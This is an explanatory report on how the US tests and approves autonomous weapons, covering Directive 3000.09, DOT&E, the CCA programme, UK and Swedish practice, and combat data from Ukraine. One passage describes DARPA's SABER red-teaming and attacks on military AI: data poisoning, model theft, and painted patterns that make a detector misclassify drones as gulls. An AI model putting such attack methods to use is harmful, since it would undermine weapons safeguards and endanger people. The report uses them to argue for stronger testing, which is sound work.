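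Fixing the scoring rules in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after the test, but the rules may still be poor. The Army's own evaluators questioned the Sergeant York's criterion even though it was set before the test. CNAS wants programme offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators. This is compatible with fixing the rules in advance if changes are made only after one test has been reported and before the next begins. Evaluators who later think of a better measure can publish its result next to the original one and say that they chose the measure afterwards.

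In adversarial testing, a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to make the AI fail. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build an example red team for military AI, with tools and methods that others can use. The attacks it covers include poisoning training data, stealing a model and using physical patterns to cause errors in what a camera system recognises. To test the interceptor, a red team might paint attacking drones with a pattern that makes the detector classify them as gulls.

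The red team's results depend on what it was allowed to know. A team with a full copy of the detector can design a much better pattern to fool it than an enemy who has only seen the interceptor fly. A pattern that works on a screen may also fail at 400 metres in drizzle. Testers should report what access the team had and whether the attack worked outdoors. SABER is a research programme, so it doesn't require any weapon programme to face such a team.

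Publishing details of the excluded trials is probably the easiest remedy. A table could give the number of trials attempted and discarded, the reason for each exclusion, and whether the system was succeeding at the time. The secrecy objection is weaker here than for publishing the full data, because a count of discarded trials reveals little about how a weapon works. Outsiders know that the Army's test agency dropped some of the Sergeant York trials because auditors reported it, but the auditors' report doesn't give the number.

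Such records will matter more if the Pentagon combines its tests as planned. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three in the office's assessments. This could expose faults earlier and reduce the number of trials needed. But DOT&E would also be using results from tests in which the contractor may have chosen the targets, coached the operators and decided which runs to keep. The contractor would therefore need to hand over the discarded runs too.

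## Who certifies that a system is ready?

In the United States, no single official certifies that an autonomous weapon is ready. One office decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, another judges whether the weapon works, and military lawyers decide whether it is lawful. Some of them can stop a weapon, while others can only report to a more senior official, who may ignore the report.

To see how the approvals fit together, suppose the US Army is buying the interceptor drone to protect airfields and DOT&E has put the programme on its oversight list.

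### One drone and its approvals

The programme manager runs the drone's development and can delay a trial or send the software back to the engineers, but a more senior acquisition official decides whether the drone goes into production. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and likelihood under Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. The manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious one goes to the executive above her and a high one to the Army's top acquisition official. Accepting a risk doesn't remove the hazard, but the decision is recorded along with who made it.

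Before the first flight, an airworthiness authority decides whether the drone may fly and within what limits. If a later version carries explosives, a weapon safety board also checks that they won't go off in storage or on the launcher. Either body can ground the drone. But both judge only safety, so an interceptor that can't hit its target could still pass both reviews.

The next step is a readiness review for operational testing, mainly to avoid wasting range time. Officials check that the crews are trained, the right version of the drone has arrived and the simulator is accredited. They can postpone the test, or go ahead despite known faults if they think the results will still be useful.

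The Army's test agency then runs the operational test with ordinary soldiers and writes an advisory report on whether the drone is effective. The agency doesn't work for the programme manager, but it belongs to the service that wants the drone.

DOT&E has more power over how a weapon is tested than over whether it is bought. By law, operational testing of a major programme can't begin until DOT&E has approved the plan, and full-rate production can't begin until DOT&E has reported on the results to the Secretary and Congress. So DOT&E can reject a plan that leaves out fog and jamming, but if the drone then fails in those conditions, the Secretary can still buy it. Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun in 1985 after DOT&E's unfavourable evaluation, but he could have chosen to keep it.

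Military lawyers review whether the drone and its intended use comply with the law, especially the law of war. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers don't run their own trials, so if the testers never flew a medical helicopter near the drone, the lawyers have little evidence of whether it can tell one from an attacker.

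The last approval, required for some autonomous weapons but not all, is the directive's senior review. Three of the Pentagon's highest officials decide whether the weapon may go into service.

| Step | Can it stop the drone? | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Can delay it | A superior can overrule her |
| Flight or weapon safety authority | Yes, by refusing clearance | A senior official may accept a known risk |
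| Readiness review | Can postpone the operational test | Officials can proceed with known faults |
| Army test agency | No, it advises | Decision-makers can disagree |
| DOT&E | Can block a test plan, but only advises on the weapon | Programmes outside its oversight don't need its approval |
| Legal review | In practice, yes | None in the 2023 directive |
| Senior review | Yes | Exemption or waiver |

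### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, a weapon that needs senior review must go through it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. At each stage, all three reviewers must approve the weapon. DOT&E doesn't have a vote, but it has a representative on the working group that supports the reviewers.

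The officials check the design and test plans at the first review and the test results at the second. At both, they consider whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it is more concrete about the limits on an attack. The weapon must finish within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. For the interceptor, those limits might be two minutes and three kilometres, which testers can check.

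Neither review comes very early. Formal development starts only after much of the design work, and "fielding" means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An experimental drone can therefore fly and even shoot before any of these officials has reviewed it.

The directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The main ones are:

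- The weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including an analysis of behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- The tests must give sufficient confidence that it works against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".
- Testers must repeatedly check whether it can withstand cyber attack.
- If it uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.
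- After initial operational testing, changes must undergo further tests to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

The second rule is demanding, because the interceptor would need something close to a trial against human opponents to satisfy it. Most publicly described trials of AI-flown aircraft would probably not be enough.

The directive also covers later software changes. Testers describe the weapon by its operating states, which for the interceptor might be patrol, track, attack and return. A new state, such as escorting a friendly aircraft, needs its own tests if DOT&E directs them. A change in how the drone moves between states, such as going straight from patrol to attack, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

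The rules set no pass mark. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Under the directive, one reviewer could accept one wrong attack in 100 encounters with friendly aircraft, and another could accept only one in 1,000, which would take about ten times as many trials to show. The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which would settle such disagreements if they were specific enough.

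### Which weapons skip the senior review

A service can work through the directive's flow chart to find out whether a weapon needs senior review. In slightly simplified form, the weapon is exempt if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does an earlier approval cover it, or will it attack only targets that an operator has selected?
2. Does it defend a base with people on it, or a crewed vehicle, against sudden or mass attacks, with an operator supervising and only equipment as its target?
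3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and against equipment?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

The airfield interceptor is probably exempt under the second question. Ships have carried automatic guns for this purpose for decades, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. The testing rules and the legal review still apply to it.

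The exemption depends on the intended use. If the Army wants to send the same interceptors to hunt drones over enemy positions, they need the senior review even if their hardware, software and test results are identical, because they are no longer defending a base. The directive also bars commanders from making this switch on their own authority.

Supervision is harder to establish. The directive requires that an operator be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Suppose 20 drones attack the airfield at 100 metres per second, and the radar picks them up three kilometres away. The operator has 30 seconds for 20 intercepts, or a second and a half each. It would take a trial with real operators to find out whether a person can notice a mistake and stop it in that time. The Army might therefore need operational test results to know whether the exemption applies, but it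 has to decide that before formal development.

For an uncrewed fighter such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the first question matters more. If a pilot orders it to attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft, it counts as semi-autonomous under the directive because a person has selected the targets. If the pilot orders it to attack any aircraft of a certain type, the software selects the targets, so it counts as autonomous. A fighter that can do both needs the senior review, even if pilots mostly select the targets themselves.

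The services largely categorize their own weapons. Pentagon rules are supposed to require them to document any exemption, and the working group advises on doubtful cases when a service asks. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive or to which weapons. Outsiders can't tell how many weapons have passed the review, failed it or avoided it.

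### The waiver, and the duty to report it

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of the Vice Chairman or one of the three Under Secretaries. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules or the services' duty to obtain a legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. The directive therefore still requires realistic testing of the weapon, but the three reviewing officials no longer have to check that it took place.

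Congress has since required the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers. The provision is now in force, and its text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

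Congress learns of a waiver only after it is granted, and can't block it under this provision. The duty to notify doesn't cover exempt weapons such as the airfield interceptor, which don't need a waiver. The provision also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so a revision won't end the duty to notify. But if the new version exempted more weapons, there would be fewer waivers to report.

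### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been published by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it hasn't released. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules.

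The memorandum says little about what should change. It tells the national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews, but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside a system's intended operating conditions. If the new directive adopted that definition, testers would also have to fly an interceptor built for clear weather in fog.

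Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. These definitions help determine which weapons must go through senior review. If the Pentagon decided that an order to attack one type of aircraft within a small area counted as selecting a "specific target group", many autonomous weapons would be reclassified as semi-autonomous and skip that review, without any change to their software.

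A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the rush in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians, and doubted that the Pentagon could analyse those risks in 90 days. He also argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country over a single accident, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

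If he is right, average failure rates are a poor guide to this risk, because an enemy who learns which false signal makes the weapon attack a friendly aircraft can produce that signal at any time.

The administration can reply that delay also harms people, since a base without interceptors is exposed to drone attacks. This is a good argument for moving quickly on the airfield interceptor, but that weapon is probably already exempt from the senior review. The argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets far from anything it is defending.

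Gallego sent six questions about friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians and what the Pentagon had told its allies, and asked for answers by 26 June. A senator's letter can't compel an answer or delay a revision.

The Pentagon has also been shortening individual approvals, for example in a memorandum on defences against drones. Hegseth reissued it in a corrected version in November 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer carried as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets a general limit of ten days for legal reviews once the lawyers have the information they need.

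### The manual for testing AI

The directive requires realistic operational testing but doesn't explain how to test a neural network. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 is meant to explain this, and it governs how programme offices and service test agencies produce the evidence. Following the manual doesn't guarantee that a weapon will be approved, and the officials who decide can ask for more evidence.

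The manual excludes reinforcement learning, so reviewers would have to decide without an agreed method what evidence is enough to approve an agent that learned air combat by trial and error.

The manual may change as well. NSPM-11 orders the Secretary to bring all relevant policies into line after the new directive comes out, and to review them every year. It also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House is to review the methods before they are published, and some may be classified. It isn't clear how they would fit with the manual, which DOT&E's office prepared for weapons and other military systems.

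### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. This cut the staff by about half according to the most common count of its earlier size, though counts vary, partly because some include contractors. In his memorandum, he justified the cut with an internal review that found redundant work and functions not required by law, which he said slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

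Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes. The Pentagon is right that DOT&E duplicates some work, because it evaluates many of the same trials as the services' own agencies. But the duplicate evaluation gave Weinberger an independent reason to cancel the Sergeant York gun.

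There seems to be no published measure of how the cut has affected testing quality. The office still produced its annual report for fiscal year 2025. A fault that a larger staff would have caught may take years to appear, and even then it would be hard to attribute to the cut. Two earlier signs would be the number of test plans DOT&E sends back for improvement and the number of trials its staff attend. Comparing both with the years before 2025 would show whether the remaining staff still check the tests themselves or mostly read other people's reports.

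The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not yet settled the Pentagon's funding.

The Pentagon wants military units to have more say in which systems are good enough. Hegseth's Project Agincourt, which began in September 2026, is supposed to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They want the Pentagon to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat.

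This could produce better evidence than a checklist, particularly if the competitions include opponents who are free to adapt. But commanders who need a weapon urgently aren't independent judges of it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate proposal for a similar command would give it operational test authority, its own budget and some power to buy equipment. If the same command chose, bought and tested a drone, it would have less reason than DOT&E to publicise a failure.

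### What Congress has proposed

Reed and Senator Chris Coons, another Democrat, introduced a bill on 8 June 2026 that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own, but it would need Congress to change a statute. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) copies long passages of the directive, including most of its testing rules, but is stricter in some places and looser in others.

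| | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Approval for fielding | Three officials | One official, who consults the Vice Chairman |
| Length of approval | No fixed period | Three years |
| Supervised defence against sudden or mass attacks | Exempt from review when defending a base, vehicle or vessel | Exempt whatever it defends |
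| Testing of these exempt weapons | Required | Not required by the bill |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review | Under Secretary can waive an updated legal review |

The earlier review and the three-year limit would tighten oversight. The bill would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that every covered system works against adaptive adversaries, even if the programme isn't on its oversight list. That would be a lot of extra work for an office that has just lost many people.

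Under the bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also promotes new military technology, would approve weapons. The bill would also remove the vote of the Under Secretary for Policy, who under the directive could block a weapon that worked well but might cause trouble with an ally.

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons also goes further in the bill than in the directive. The bill's testing section applies only to systems covered by its general policy, which excludes exempt weapons. The statutory testing rules would therefore not cover the airfield interceptor, and the Army could argue that interceptors sent forward were exempt too. Directive 3000.09 would still require testing under its present wording, but the purpose of a law is to keep that requirement in place if the wording changes.

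One clause lets the Under Secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. This looks like a drafting mistake. The sponsors may have meant *no* longer than one year, but the clause as written sets no upper limit.

Another exception covers weapons that no person continuously monitors. The Secretary could use such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided that he notified the defence committees and none of them objected within 30 days. To make that finding, he would need to compare supervised and unsupervised systems against the same opponents in the same conditions, which public trials have rarely done. A court might strike down the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983.

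The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee put language similar to the bill's into its annual defence bill, *S. 4784* (2026), which it sent to the full Senate on 15 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's version also requires a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central store of data on failures and near misses. The central store could be especially useful to testers, who now learn about other programmes' accidents mostly by chance.

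The House committee's version instead orders the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and as of mid-November they had yet to negotiate and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Coons–Reed rules were therefore still a proposal.

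Congress may reconsider them if the final bill leaves them out. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027. President Trump could still veto a bill that he thought slowed the military's adoption of AI.

### How Britain and Sweden divide the work

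Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E. Its main rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The publication covers all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers weapons whether or not they use AI. A rule-based interceptor could therefore fall under the American directive but largely outside the British rules.

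JSP 936 requires project teams to assess and manage an AI system's risks from planning through to use. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, so a supervised defensive weapon that might hit airliners could need a more senior decision than a less dangerous autonomous one. The American exemptions depend more on what the weapon is for. The British approach seems more sensible in principle, but it relies on the project team to estimate the risk honestly at the start, when the team has the least evidence.

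The ordinary safety rules still apply alongside JSP 936. For military aircraft, a named commander, called a duty holder, is personally accountable for the risk to life, and a regulator, separate from the programme, checks compliance. The duty holder relies on a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and can refuse to let the aircraft fly. This makes at least one person clearly responsible, whereas in the American sequence it can be hard to say afterwards which of half a dozen officials should have stopped a weapon.

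Britain adopted this system after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and officials had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the document was full of errors. He concluded that competent work on it would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Too many people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and had treated the safety case as a form to complete.

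Sweden, where Saab has flown AI agents in the Gripen E, has public rules for the legal part of the process. A 2007 government ordinance requires the armed forces and other agencies to submit weapon projects to a delegation that includes legal, military, medical and technical experts. If the delegation finds a legal problem, it can urge the agency to change the design, consider another weapon or restrict how troops use it. The agency can appeal to the government.

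A mixed group like this has an advantage in reviewing autonomous weapons. A lawyer on her own may not realise that a detector's 97 percent score came from pictures of a single airfield, but an engineer on the panel could tell her. But the delegation judges only whether a weapon is lawful, so someone else has to decide whether it works.

Sweden and Britain also have a stronger duty than the United States to carry out legal reviews. Both belong to the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires members to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty and requires these reviews through its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. It could therefore change when and how its lawyers review an autonomous weapon by revising the directive, but Britain and Sweden could not drop the review without breaching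 or leaving the treaty.

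## What happens when production and fielding start before testing ends?

On 17 June 2026, the US Air Force ordered the first production models of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Neither of the two designs had fired a live missile, and the Air Force did not plan to choose their main combat software for another year. This overlap between testing and production is called concurrency. It can get weapons to troops much sooner, but a fault found in later tests means repairing or scrapping the weapons already built.

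### From first flight to production in ten months

General Atomics built the YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril built the YFQ-44A. Both designations lose the "Y" when the aircraft go into production. General Atomics' aircraft first flew on 27 August 2025, according to ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025), and Anduril's followed in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Not every later event has a formal label in public accounts, so some classifications below are judgements based on who ran the event and what they wanted to learn.

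| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-42A | Developmental testing |
| October 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-44A | Developmental testing |
| February 2026 | Weapons integration | Developmental testing |
| April 2026 | Air Force operators fly the YFQ-44A | Experiment by users |
| 17 June 2026 | Production contracts | Purchase decision |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires a live missile at a simulated target | Developmental testing |
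| 20–24 July 2026 | Exercise at Creech Air Force Base | Exercise that supplied operational test data |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A in flight | Demonstration, with data for developmental testing |
| 26 October 2026 | Two FQ-44As manoeuvre together | Demonstration |
| Reported 2 December 2026 | YFQ-42 launches a missile from its internal bay | Developmental testing |
| Planned for late 2026 | Emerald Flag | Test exercise |

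The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) describes the February work as a new phase of developmental testing.

In April, the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the aircraft in combat, flew the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, independently controlled the prototype. They used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the take-off and give the aircraft tasks in flight. An Anduril executive cited in Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone* said a handful of maintainers with a couple of days' training could prepare it for its next flight.

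This early evidence is useful because an aircraft that only the company's engineers can maintain would be a burden at a remote base. But it comes from an experimental unit working beside a test wing, not an ordinary squadron. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* presents the sorties as a way to develop tactics and procedures sooner, not as an operational test. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter purchases, said that working this closely with operators let the Air Force "trade operational risk with acquisition risk". He presumably meant that it could accept a less proven aircraft to get it sooner.

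A YFQ-42A crashed in California the same month, shortly after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, test flights of that model stopped for roughly six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. The repaired version had therefore flown for about five weeks at most when the Air Force ordered production. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision to choose two suppliers, but that doesn't address whether five weeks were enough to test the fix. A crash alone is not a reason to delay production, since prototypes are built partly to reveal such faults. Outsiders would need to know the cause of the crash and the number of flights since then to judge the fix.

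Udinmwen (2026) reported the July missile shot, a first for the programme, on 18 July in *USAF's Autonomous AI fighter drone just fired a 'real' AMRAAM air-to-air missile*. Military Times reporter Stassis adds that the target was simulated, so the shot tested the launch and the chain of commands behind it but could not end in a real hit.

The Creech exercise in Nevada came closest to operational testing, but it took place a month after the production order. Military operators ran the ground and flight operations for both models, according to an Air Force statement in TWZ's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives at Creech AFB for Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026). Crews serviced and refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded inert missiles and sent the aircraft up again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The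 Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the service's operational test agency, collected data. Its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said such exercises could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", as MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports. But the missiles were inert and the combat was simulated, so the exercise mostly tested whether a unit could keep the aircraft flying from an unfamiliar base.

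In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level commands, which the drone's software interpreted and carried out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force said it planned to use the data in developmental testing, which means this testing was still under way four months after the order. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that on 26 October two FQ-44As flew in formation and made coordinated combat manoeuvres for the first time. They used Shield AI's Hivemind, the software that flew the Navy's target drones in December 2025.

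In late September, the FQ-42 had not yet fired a live missile, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported a launch on 2 December, more than five months after the production order. The Air Force also planned to include the aircraft in Emerald Flag, an exercise that Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* links to progress on their autonomy software.

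### What the Air Force bought before testing it

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* claims that both aircraft "meet rigorous mission requirements" and are ready for full-scale manufacturing. The manufacturing claim is plausible, at least for Anduril, which says it built prototypes with the tools and processes it will use in full-rate production. The claim about mission requirements is harder to accept in full, because much of what a CCA does on a mission depends on software that the Air Force has not yet chosen.

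Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply that software in two six-month rounds. The winner is supposed to meet the criteria for initial operational use by summer 2027. If the system under test is defined as an exact combination of hardware and software, the Air Force approved production before that system existed.

Its defence is that it buys the aircraft and the software separately. Standard interfaces owned by the government let it move software from any of the companies between aircraft. If the chosen software has a fault, engineers can load a better version without taking the aircraft apart, although they then have to work out which earlier test results still apply. But the competition could also reveal a problem with the aircraft, perhaps that the best tactics need a sensor with a wider view or more computing power than the aircraft carries. By then the factories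 will have delivered some aircraft without the necessary hardware.

None of the accounts of these events describes a trial in which pilots could try anything to beat a CCA. The Air Force may have held such a trial without announcing it. The software competition would be a good occasion for one. Testers could freeze each company's software, fly all three versions on the same model of aircraft and let the same pilots look for ways to defeat them.

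The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators a capability they need. This sensibly puts some of the risk on the supplier, but it also gives the supplier a financial interest in the trial results, which makes independent opponents and scorers even more important.

Outsiders can't tell how much the Air Force is risking. The first contracts cover three production lots, but the service has withheld their value and how many of each aircraft they cover, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the auditors' yearly review of expensive weapon programmes, has no separate assessment of the CCA. Most of the public evidence comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers.

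### What overlap saves

Suppose testing the interceptor drone takes 18 months and building the first 500 takes 12. If the manufacturer waits for the last test result, the troops have all 500 after 30 months. If it starts after six months of testing, they have them after 18. The manufacturer also learns sooner which parts are hard to make, and it doesn't have to lay off trained workers while the testers finish.

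Some overlap between production and testing is unavoidable because operational testing requires a few production models. Anduril's contract includes an initial group of FQ-44As for testing and validation and for eventual use by operational units.

The cost of starting production early depends on how many aircraft the factory has delivered when a fault appears. Suppose a stronger wing joint for the interceptor costs $200 on the production line but $3,000 as a later repair, and engineers estimate a 40 percent chance that testing will show it is needed. Building 500 interceptors before testing ends then adds an expected $560,000 to the cost (500 × 0.4 × $2,800), while building 50 adds $56,000. This is why programmes often begin with small batches and increase production as tests rule out expensive faults.

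A CCA costs much more to repair. The Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at less than about $30 million each. If each repair cost $1.5 million, or 5 percent of $30 million, fixing 150 aircraft would cost $225 million. Fixing a fault like the one behind the April crash, which needed only new software, might cost very little per aircraft.

### What late repairs have cost

The F-35 is the best-known example. Early in the programme, Michael Sullivan of GAO, Congress's audit agency, criticised the plan to test and produce the fighter at the same time. "We think that they should fly before they buy," he told a House subcommittee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon went ahead, and in 2013 GAO reported that the Pentagon expected to spend about $1.7 billion reworking aircraft from the early production lots.

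A similar problem arose with a later upgrade. Lockheed Martin began building F-35s with new hardware, called TR-3, before its software worked properly. To stabilise the software, the programme cut it down and disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The services agreed to accept the aircraft in that state. By the end of September 2025, the company had delivered 158 F-35s with the new hardware, and DOT&E reported that none of those received by the US services were ready for combat. Besides the repair bill, the cost in such a case includes the money spent on fighters that the services can't yet send to war.

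Similarly, GAO's 2026 assessment found that the US Navy had received 15 of a planned 73 air-cushion landing craft by August 2025, before completing operational testing. The Navy has to install improvements to the craft's electrical power system before it can finish that testing.

Sometimes the units already built are not worth fixing. The US Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that do not meet soldiers' needs. GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army will put them in storage, though it may use some for testing.

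An early test can also mislead if the prototype differs from the production aircraft. The US Navy wanted to base its production decision for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft, partly on the 2019 to 2021 flights of a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for. DOT&E judged the evidence inadequate because the Navy's design differed from the prototype in its internal structures, communications, network architecture and fuel system. The prototype had also flown with a Boeing ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one planned for the fleet.

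The Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2023 that starting MQ-25 production before the end of testing risked higher costs and more delay. The Navy started in May 2026 anyway, Legis1 reports, with testing due to continue until the end of fiscal year 2029. For more than three years, then, tests could reveal a fault in aircraft the Navy has already bought at an estimated $256 million each. CCA production will probably avoid part of this problem if Anduril's prototypes are close to the production model. But the June contracts cover further development as well as production, so the designs may still change.

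### Combat as a test in Ukraine

Ukraine has taken overlap much further, because its troops use many weapons in combat while developers are still working on them. Drone units often send videos, flight logs and complaints directly to the manufacturers. Some manufacturers keep workshops near the front, where an engineer can hear that a radio link failed and try another frequency the same week. Since July 2025, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, has offered foreign companies a similar arrangement. A company sends its product and trains Ukrainian users online, and the users try it at the front and report back.

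Russian troops are a more realistic opponent than any test range can provide. They use their own jammers at full power, hide among real buildings and trees, study captured drones, and may be killed if they fail. Nobody has told them to avoid tactics that would spoil a trial, and no safety rule makes them turn back at a boundary.

The results are still hard to interpret, mainly because many drones never come back. Suppose a unit launches the interceptor 200 times. It records 80 hits on video and 30 clear misses, and loses contact with the other 90. A developer who counts only the recorded attempts gets a success rate of 73 percent (80 of 110). The true rate could be anywhere from 40 percent, if all 90 missed, to 85 percent, if they all hit.

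The flights with records also aren't typical of the rest. An interceptor that meets weak jamming may send back a complete log, while one that meets strong jamming disappears. The developer could then read hundreds of logs and conclude that jamming is a minor problem. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its survivors.

Troops under fire have more urgent tasks than recording the visibility, distance and software version before each launch. They also modify their drones, so two interceptors of the same model may be different systems. Under a Ukrainian scheme, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and can spend them on new equipment, but they have little reason to submit videos of misses.

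Comparisons between weapons can be misleading even when the records are complete, because commanders tend to give new equipment to their best people. Suppose expert crews hit 60 percent of their targets with either an old interceptor or a new one, and ordinary crews hit 30 percent with either. If experts make 80 of the new model's first 100 flights but only 20 of the old model's first 100, the new model hits 54 percent of its targets and the old one 36 percent, even though the two are equally good.

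A result can also go out of date within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur guided artillery shell hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the figure was 6 percent. An average over the whole period would not describe the shell's performance at either point.

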